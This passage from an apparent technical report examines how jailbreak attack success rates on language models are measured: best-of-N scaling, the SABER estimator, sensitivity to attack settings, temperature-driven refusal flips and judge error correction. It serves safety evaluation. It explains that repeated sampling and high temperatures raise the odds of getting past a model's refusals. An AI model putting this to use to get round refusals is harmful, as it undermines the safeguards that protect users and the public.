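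Even with equal response limits, the attacks use different amounts of computation, because rewriting makes extra model calls to revise and check its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, so they do not know how much the rates would vary between runs.

The DeepInception results are easier to interpret. If every goal had the same 32% chance of success, five independent attempts at each would have succeeded at least once on about 85% of them. The measured rate was 66%, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others and is consistent with the formula for unequal goals.

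### Predicting the score at a thousand attempts

Testing every goal a thousand times takes a lot of compute. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER ("scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk"), which estimates ASR@1000 from about 100 attempts per goal.

Estimating p as the share of successful attempts for each goal and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^K does not work for the hard goals. If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, the estimate of p is zero, and the formula predicts that no attempt will ever succeed. The true probability might be 0.5%, in which case at least one of a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed.

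SABER instead estimates how the probabilities are spread across all the goals. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at p is proportional to

**p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)**

A small α means that many goals have a success probability close to zero. If α and β are both below 1, the curve is U-shaped, and most goals are either very hard or very easy. SABER sets α and β to the values that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. This allows for goals that had no successes in 100 attempts but may still have a small chance of success.

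The share of goals still unbroken after K attempts is the average of (1 − p)^K over this distribution. For large K it is close to a simple power of K, which gives the scaling law

**ASR@K ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)**

where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For most of their results, Feng and colleagues use a version that starts from the measured score at m attempts and needs only α:

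**ASR@K ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@m) × (m/K)^α**

Suppose an attack has broken 75% of the goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.37. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)^0.37, or about 0.43. The unbroken share falls from 25% to about 11%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is about 89%.

A larger α therefore means that an attacker achieves the remaining goals in fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts their formula. An attacker who achieves 75% of goals with 100 attempts at each would need about 7,700 attempts per goal to reach 95% if α were 0.37, and about 750 if α were 0.8.

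#### How well the predictions did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They ran 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of them at random and predicted ASR@1000. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge:

| Attack | Measured ASR@1000 | Shortcut | SABER |
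|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The paper's abstract gives SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points, 86.2% below the shortcut's 12.04, but its introduction gives 1.25 points, or 89.6% below. The 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right.

SABER's estimate was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, and its largest error was about six points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to underestimate, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

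They also used the formula in reverse, to predict how many attempts an attack needs to break 95% of the goals. With 200 measured attempts per goal, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The same data show a real crossing like the one between models A and B, but between two attacks on one model. On GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation has a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM but overtakes it at about 15 attempts and leads by 17 points at 1,000. The fitted distributions help explain why. ADV-LLM's average success probability is about 27%, against 15% for text augmentation, but its distribution is U-shaped, with an α of only 0.16. This means that ADV-LLM succeeds on many goals almost immediately and makes slow progress on the rest.

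An evaluator with a limited budget must also choose between more goals and more attempts per goal. Feng and colleagues simulated a budget of 10,000 attempts and got the most stable estimate of α from about 1,000 goals with ten attempts each. In the HarmBench data, with around 800 attempts in total, 80 goals with ten attempts each gave an average error of 3.0 points. Both 40 goals with 20 attempts each and 159 goals with five each gave slightly larger errors, about 3.4 to 3.5 points.

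#### Where the assumptions fail

A Beta distribution can't represent a share of goals that never break, so SABER predicts that ASR@K will approach 100% as K grows. It would keep predicting increases for model B, whose ASR stops at 10%. Hard refusals or an external filter could produce such unbreakable goals. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the goals never breaks and the ASR levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate, because a finite test can't easily distinguish a goal with p = 0 from one with p = 0.0001.

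SABER also assumes that attempts on a goal are independent and have the same chance of success. Attempts within a search don't meet this condition if the attack learns from its failures, as the rewriting attack in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment does. The assumption also fails if the provider blocks an attacker's account after ten suspicious requests.

The Beta curve fit acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, Feng and colleagues found borderline results or too many goals near 0 or 1. They argue that SABER still predicts well when the fit is poor, and its error was below 2.5 points in the two clear failures, but the borderline case had the six-point miss. The fitted α and β apply only to one combination of prompt set, attack, target model and judge, so an evaluator who changes any of these has to fit them again.

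Predictions far beyond a thousand attempts look less reliable. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested SABER's law on small open models with up to 10,000 attempts per goal. The exponent should have stayed at α, but it rose with the number of attempts. A fixed α would therefore underestimate the ASR at large K, which is consistent with the errors that Feng and colleagues observed. Any finite prompt set also has a hardest goal. At very large K, that goal largely determines the curve, so the measured growth reflects that one prompt more than the model.

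### One attack, many settings

The name of an attack does not fully specify a test, because most attacks have settings of their own. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to the common practice of publishing the ASR for only one or a few of them. They propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best setting with the average:

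**VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR**

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one tested setting breaks.

In one experiment, they ran the attack PAIR on Mistral 7B with 100 HarmBench requests. They tested each of three prompt templates with one, two and three rounds, for nine settings in all. The best setting had an ASR of 69%, and the mean over all nine was 39.7%. The VSM is therefore (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of the requests, 19 percentage points more than the best template alone.

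Both measures depend heavily on which settings the tester chooses. The mean of 39.7% includes one-round settings, which averaged only 20%. Leaving them out would raise the mean to 49.5% and lower the VSM to 0.28. Using only the three-round settings would lower the VSM to 0.14, and the same attack would seem much less sensitive to its settings.

Union Coverage has the same problem as the 392-to-1 comparison, on a smaller scale. Its 88% comes from three tries per goal, while the best template's 69% comes from one. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other because they break different goals. To show this, they would have needed to run the best template three times and compare the result with 88%. The templates' published rates with three rounds, 53%, 55% and 69%, give some indication. If the templates had succeeded independently, together they would have broken about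 93% of the goals. They broke 88%, so their successes overlapped more than chance would predict. An attacker who tries all three still breaks more goals than with one, but may gain just as much from repeating the best.

The second attack in the study, bijection learning, varied far more. Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings on each of three models:

| Target model | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
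|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama, a developer who knew only the best setting's result would expect 17 of the 100 goals to be at risk, but the tested settings together broke 43. The mean is harder to use because it includes settings that no attacker would keep using after a trial run. On both Llama and Qwen, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded, and including them only lowers the mean and raises the VSM.

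Maple and colleagues want to report the best setting's result alongside the other figures. They anticipate the objection that the best result is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do, and they accept it as a valid summary of the strongest single setting. Union Coverage is probably the more useful addition for someone defending a model, because it includes goals that the best setting misses. The VSM is more useful for comparing attacks. An attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 averages only 16% over its settings, while one with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 averages 40%. The second may be more dangerous when the attacker has no way of finding the best setting. Neither comparison is fair unless the testers explored a similar range of settings for both attacks.

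### Any success or every success

ASR@K and Union Coverage both count a goal as broken after a single success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a goal only if all k trials succeed. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is p^k, which falls as k grows, while the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises. The two rules agree only when k is 1 or p is 0 or 1.

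Applied to the two invented models with five attempts per goal, the rules give opposite rankings:

| Counting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 22.6% | 9.9% |
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| All five attempts succeed | below 0.0001% | 0.8% |

On every test item, attacks against Model A occasionally succeed, so it looks bad under the any-success rule and almost perfect under the all-success rule. Of the three measures, only the share of successful attempts has an expected value that does not depend on the number of attempts.

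Monteuuis and colleagues tried the stricter rule on four attacks and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. PAIR's, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The stricter rule produced these drops by removing cases where the judge gave conflicting verdicts, so the drops do not show that the target models behaved inconsistently. They disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, which made its verdicts repeatable. The size of the drops is uncertain because the paper refers to an evaluation set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

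The all-success rule can also guide the search for an attack. Monteuuis and colleagues compared attack prompts accepted after one harmful verdict during the search with prompts accepted only after ten in a row. In the later ten-out-of-ten test, the second group's ASR was 12 to 30 points higher. Two papers could therefore report different results for the same named attack because one screened its prompts more strictly.

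Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. This is true when someone wants to share the prompt or build a service on it, and developers also find a repeatable failure easier to diagnose. But a person who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer and can ignore the refusals. For that kind of harm, a score that counts a prompt only if it succeeds on every attempt would be misleading, because a tester could make almost any model look safe by adding attempts.

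## Setting temperature and repeating the test

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on both the request and the model's decoding settings, which control how software turns the model's predictions into text. Changing these settings can greatly affect what an attacker gets by asking repeatedly, even if the average ASR barely changes.

### How a model picks its next token

At each step, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A program called a decoder converts the scores into probabilities and chooses one token. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of token i is

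**pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_V/T)]**

where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
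| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

If token 1 began a refusal and the other three began an answer, the chance of an answer would rise from 13% at a temperature of 0.5 to 55% at 2.0. The model then uses the chosen token to help predict the next one, so a different first token can lead to a different response.

Refusals often begin with the same words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) found that, under greedy decoding on one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2.0, 43% of the responses to prompts it had refused diverged from the greedy response within the first four tokens. About half of these matched no known refusal phrase, and the rest refused in other words.

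Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the decoder chooses one. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1.0 would keep the first three tokens and drop the fourth.

The decoder makes its random choices with an algorithm that generates a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. If nothing else changes, the same seed gives the same response. Fixing the seed makes a test easier to repeat, but the result is only one of many the model could have produced.

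### Why answers can vary at temperature 0

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, because it would divide by zero. Most software treats this setting as greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. Responses can still differ between runs because computers round the results of arithmetic. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is selected.

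The order of additions changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits up long sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers the main reason that model services give varying answers. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this variation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports rare differences among thousands of fixed-seed responses from OpenAI's service.

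These differences seldom turn a refusal into compliance. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, changed the batch conditions at temperature 0 for three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. An automated scorer changed its safety label in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and found that 17 were real, which implies a true rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals worded differently. In a separate test of 55 suspected changes, 22 recurred on standard software and none recurred on software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size.

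### How often decisions flip

Random sampling has a much larger effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any attack, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In the October 2026 version of the study, each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

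A prompt flips if its responses don't all get the same label. Across all 20 responses, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. The share was smaller at any single temperature:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
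| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Larsen also defines a Safety Stability Index (SSI) for each prompt:

**SSI = number of responses with the most common label / number of responses**

One request for copyrighted material received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its SSI is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

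The SSI measures consistency rather than safety, so a model that always complied would score a perfect 1. Gemma had the highest average SSI, 0.965, but refused least often, in 78.5% of responses. Qwen 3 refused most often, in 92.5%, and tied for the lowest SSI.

#### How much of this was the judge

Some flips came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. To find them, Larsen looked for prompts where all five responses at temperature 0 were identical. Qwen 2.5 had 154 such prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 were judge noise. The true number could be much higher, because this check doesn't cover the other 722 prompts. If the judge was equally inconsistent on those, its noise alone would have been enough to flip about 51 prompts in total. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only one of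 643 prompts with identical responses.

The three-way labels also produced flips that a yes-or-no score would not record. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

Copyright requests were by far the least stable category. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found an average SSI of 0.57 for the 112 copyright requests, 89% of which were unstable. The average was 0.82 for misinformation, 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for self-harm, though there were only 15 self-harm prompts. Most of the instability in the study probably comes from copyright requests, so an evaluator who leaves them out should expect fewer flips.

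#### What one sample can tell

Larsen next asked how well a few responses from Llama 3.1 8B predicted the most common label among all five at the same temperature. This analysis used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Temperature | One response sampled | Three responses sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures are somewhat too high because the sampled responses are among the five that determine the majority. Sampling all five gives 100% by definition, so the study can't show whether five responses are enough at the higher temperatures.

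Larsen concludes that tests with one response per prompt can seriously misrepresent a model's safety. This is true of individual prompts, but less so of an average over many. At temperature 1.0, 23.6% of Llama's prompts flipped. Even if each of these had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, the ASR on all 876 prompts would have a 95% margin of only about ±1.6 percentage points from the choice of seed. With 50 prompts, the margin would be ±6.7 points.

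One response per prompt is a poor guide to what a persistent user could get. Across the four models, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model (13%), but only 3.0% of the individual responses at temperature 1.0 complied fully.

### The same average, a different best of 49

The best result can change while the average stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request from Llama 2 Chat and found that raising the temperature, top-k or top-p mostly left the 13B model's single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) near 20% but raised its best-of-49 ASR, because it changed how the chances of success were spread across the prompts.

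Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the first 20 succeed 80% of the time, another 40 succeed 10% of the time, and the last 40 still never succeed. The single-attempt ASR is 20% at both temperatures. With 49 attempts per prompt, it stays at 20% at the low temperature but rises to about 60% at the higher one.

This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, whose attack the experiment re-examined. They argued that some decoding settings make a model more likely to comply on a single attempt. The settings made little difference to the 13B model until the temperature went well above 1.0. The 7B model fits their claim better, because its attack success rate on a single attempt rose noticeably with temperature.

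The 83% ASR reported earlier for the 7B model, from 50 plain repeats, was measured at a temperature of 2.0. Chat services usually use much lower temperatures, so the figure shows what repetition can do under extreme conditions rather than what an ordinary user would see.

### Hidden behaviour or incoherent text

High measured compliance rates after many repeats have two possible explanations. The model may have a small but real chance of complying that a single test can miss, or random sampling may produce garbled text that the judge mistakes for compliance.

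Nguyen and colleagues ran their test of 100 unaltered requests per goal at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. For the same 50 AdvBench goals and the same model, Llama 2 7B, they got very different rates:

| How they decided success | ASR with 100 responses per goal |
|---|---|
| At least one response without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
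| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual check | about 42% |

Incoherent text explains part of this. Nguyen and colleagues found responses that contained words from the request but did not answer it, and the phrase-matching judge counts these responses as successes.

False positives are unlikely to explain the 50%, although in principle they could. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses would report a success rate of about 50% after 100 attempts on a model that never complied. But the manual check found at least one real success for about 21 of the 50 goals, compared with 25 for the strictest judge, and largely agreed with that judge's positive verdicts. The check did, however, rely on one author's subjective judgement, without written criteria. Nguyen and colleagues lean towards hidden unsafe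 behaviour as the explanation and present it as a hypothesis.

The 83% result deserves more suspicion. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier released by Huang and colleagues, which also produced the 80% in the table. Huang and colleagues had noticed that it flagged some responses consisting only of special markers, and they had to filter these out. Meaningless output is more likely at a temperature of 2.0, and nobody has published a manual check of the responses behind the 83%.

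Howard and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can give a coherent answer to a prompt it has refused. They tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts at a temperature of 2.0, using settings that remove unlikely tokens, and did not count degenerate text. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent response other than a refusal in ten samples. These responses were not necessarily harmful, since about half of the prompts were harmless requests, some of which the models had refused by mistake.

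Incoherence can also make a model look safer. In Larsen's study, full compliance was rarest at the highest temperature, and Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too muddled to help with the request. The same garbled text can raise or lower the ASR, depending on the judge.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

Most of this evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Larsen warns that larger ones may behave differently. In the 2026 tests, stability did not simply rise with size. The largest model that Howard and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8 27B, was one of the least stable. On one of their three prompt sets, only 84% of its responses at temperature 2.0 preserved a greedy refusal, the lowest figure in the study, compared with 95% for Gemma 4 12B. Within the Gemma 4 family, the smallest model was more stable than the middle one.

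In Kadadekar's test of batch effects on 15 models, flip rates also varied widely, from 0% to 2.39%. The kind of safety training had no detectable effect on them. The best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often its output changed at all, which an evaluator can measure without a safety judge.

There is less evidence for commercial models. Repeated attempts sharply raised the ASR of GPT-4.1-mini in the SABER experiments, but those used attacks rather than plain requests. The studies of flips and plain repeats did not include the largest commercial models, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for those models. Repeating the test on them is still worthwhile, because a single refusal may hide a small chance of compliance.

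### Choosing the settings

The main test should use the deployed product's settings, including temperature, top-p, top-k and system prompt. If users can change the temperature, the evaluator should also test the highest value allowed. Kadadekar also recommends matching the batch conditions, though this matters far less than temperature.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding a deterministic test as a control. At temperature 0, with software that removes batch effects, a difference between two model versions' results can't come from random sampling. This test should not replace the main one, because it hides the variation users will see. The judge should also run at temperature 0, and having it score some saved responses twice will show how much noise remains in its scores.

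The number of repeats depends on the temperature and on the purpose of the test. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more above that. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) instead uses fewer responses as the temperature rises, with 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

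They recommend different numbers because they have different aims. Larsen wants to find the model's usual decision, which is easy when responses barely vary. Broadwater is looking for rare failures and expects them to appear sooner at higher temperatures. In Broadwater's calibration test, however, the failure rate rose only from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0, which hardly justifies cutting the number of responses by 80%. If a failure has a 1% chance of appearing in each response, a test of 20 responses would miss it 82% of the time, and a test of 100 would miss it 37% of the time. At temperature 0, many of the 100 responses may also be nearly identical. Larsen's schedule is the better starting point for an average ASR, but a search for rare failures needs many responses at the temperature people actually use.

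For an average single-attempt ASR, the evaluator can calculate what repeats are worth. With n randomly chosen goals and r independent responses to each, the approximate 95% margin of error is

**±1.96 × √((b + w/r)/n)**

where b is the variance of the success probabilities pᵢ between goals, and w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between responses to the same goal. Repeats reduce only the second part. The two invented models from the discussion of attempts show the difference:

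| Test | Model A (every goal at 5%) | Model B (a tenth of goals at 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 goals, 1 response each | ±2.1 points | ±2.3 points |
| 400 goals, 10 responses each | ±0.7 points | ±1.8 points |
| 4,000 goals, 1 response each | ±0.7 points | ±0.7 points |

For model B, adding new goals reduces uncertainty much more than repeating existing ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from which goals are in the set. An evaluator who only wants to describe the model's behaviour on a fixed list of goals can leave out b, and repeats then help as much as they do for model A. A pilot with five or ten responses per goal gives a rough estimate of both quantities. Measuring ASR@K directly still takes at least K responses for every goal without a success so far.

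## Checking the judge against human labels

Testing more goals and repeating each test reduces the random error in a score but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. An evaluator measures those mistakes by having people label some of the responses and comparing their labels with the judge's.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is the list of refusal phrases. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same response the same verdict, but it doesn't check whether the response answers the request. In one of their attacks, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, yet phrase matching counts such responses as successful attacks.

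A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort responses into harmful and harmless. Mazeika and colleagues made HarmBench's classifier by training Llama 2 13B to imitate GPT-4. In each of 15 rounds, both models labelled at least 10,000 responses, and the cases where they disagreed went into the training data. An evaluator can download such a classifier and know it won't change without warning, but its training fixes which responses it labels harmful.

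The third kind of judge is a general language model given written instructions. It receives the request, the response and a question, such as whether the response complies, and returns a yes, a no or a grade. It is the easiest kind to adapt to a new policy, though rewording its instructions can change its verdicts.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human labelling, with some using more than one method. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none.

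### Measuring a judge's errors

Three rates describe how a judge's flags compare with human labels:

**true positive rate (TPR, or recall) = harmful responses flagged / all harmful responses**

**false positive rate (FPR) = harmless responses flagged / all harmless responses**

**precision = harmful responses flagged / all responses flagged**

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges on 300 responses. Three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and the other 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Of the 300 responses, 110 (37%) were harmful. The last column shows the attack success rate (ASR) that each judge would produce, calculated from the error rates.

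| Judge | Kind | TPR | FPR | Agreement with people | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Phrase matching | 90.9% | 64.2% | 56.0% | 74% |
| Llama Guard | Classifier | 39.1% | 9.0% | 72.0% | 20% |
| HarmBench | Classifier | 87.3% | 26.8% | 78.3% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Classifier | 89.1% | 13.2% | 87.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | Language model | 90.9% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | Language model | 94.5% | 11.6% | 90.7% | 42% |

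The phrase list flagged 222 responses, of which 100 were harmful, so its precision was 45%. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels about equally often, but the ASR would be 20% using Llama Guard and 49% using the HarmBench classifier. This is because Llama Guard's errors were mostly harmful responses it missed, while the HarmBench classifier mostly erred by flagging harmless responses.

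Agreement is even less informative when harmful responses are rare. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 responses to GCG attacks on two Llama models and found 48 harmful ones. OpenAI's Moderation classifier missed 35 of these and wrongly flagged 45 others, but agreed with the labels on 92% of responses. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%.

Published error rates don't always follow the standard definitions. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge has a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate (the share of harmful responses missed) of 9.6%. Those percentages correspond to 10 and 26 responses out of all 270 in the check. The standard rates divide the 10 false positives by the number of harmless responses and the 26 false negatives by the number of harmful ones. With totals calculated from the judge's published precision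 of 94.4%, both rates are about 13%.

### How the errors change a score

Let α be the true share of harmful responses, with one attempt per goal. The judge flags a share TPR of the harmful responses and a share FPR of the rest, so

**expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally unsafe models can get different scores from the same judge. Both models comply with half of the requests, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. Only the kinds of mistake differ:

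| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |
| Second model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

The first model appears 14 percentage points safer. Publishing the judge's accuracy for each model would not reveal the problem.

Wan and colleagues' test had a similar result. They labelled 22 of Llama 2's 520 responses as harmful (4.2%) and 26 of Llama 3's (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier flagged 17 of the 22 but only 10 of the 26. Including false alarms, the classifier's ASR was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look less than half as vulnerable, although the human labels showed little difference. Of the 16 harmful Llama 3 responses that the classifier missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The numbers are small, and the gap between the classifier's two ASRs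 was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite another team's finding that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive harmless way of answering, which two judges often mistook for compliance but rarely did with other models' harmless answers. The attack can also affect the judge's error rate, for instance if a nonsense suffix makes the target model ramble in a way that the judge tends to flag. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and attack.

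The formula also shows when the score is too high or too low. A model that never complies has an expected ASR equal to the FPR, which would be 16% or 30% with the rates in the table. A model that always complies has an expected ASR equal to the TPR. The score is correct on average only when α equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 40% for the first pair of rates and 75% for the second. On average, the score is too high when α is below that value and too low when α is above it. Even if the judge has the same error rates on every model, the measured differences between models are smaller than the true ones. With either pair of rates, a true difference of ten percentage points would appear as six.

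### Working back to the true rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

**α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. For the two models it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 0.5.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, and its score gives no information about α. If they are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the inputs. An error of one percentage point in the ASR becomes 1.7 points after division by 0.6, and ten points after division by 0.1. The estimate is negative if the measured ASR is below the estimated FPR.

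The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. Without their adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin is

**±1.96 × √[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)**

where n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. Suppose α is 25%, the judge scores 400 responses, and people label 100 of each kind:

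| TPR | FPR | Uncorrected ASR | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 30% | 25% ± 8 points |
| 0.76 | 0.16 | 31% | 25% ± 12 points |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 52.5% | 25% ± 92 points |

The correction helps with the first two judges but not with the third. At this value of α, errors on harmless responses count nine times as much in the formula as errors on harmful ones, because (1 − α)² is nine times α². An evaluator testing a fairly safe model should therefore use most of the human labels on harmless responses.

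*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an evaluator can reuse one set of judge error rates for several models only if those rates are the same for all of them. In the example of the two equally unsafe models, applying the first model's rates to the second would give (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73% instead of 50%.

A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. The result is TPR × α, the share of all responses that are harmful and flagged by the judge. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed, so it is too low unless the judge misses none. Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has a precision of 90% when half of the responses are harmful, but only 32% when 5% are. A precision measured in one test may therefore be wrong for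 another, even if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

### Four judges on the same responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared HarmBench's classifier with three small language models that received short written instructions. All four judged the same 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each of which had labels from three people. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful, and they also give the ASR that each judge would have reported:

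| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

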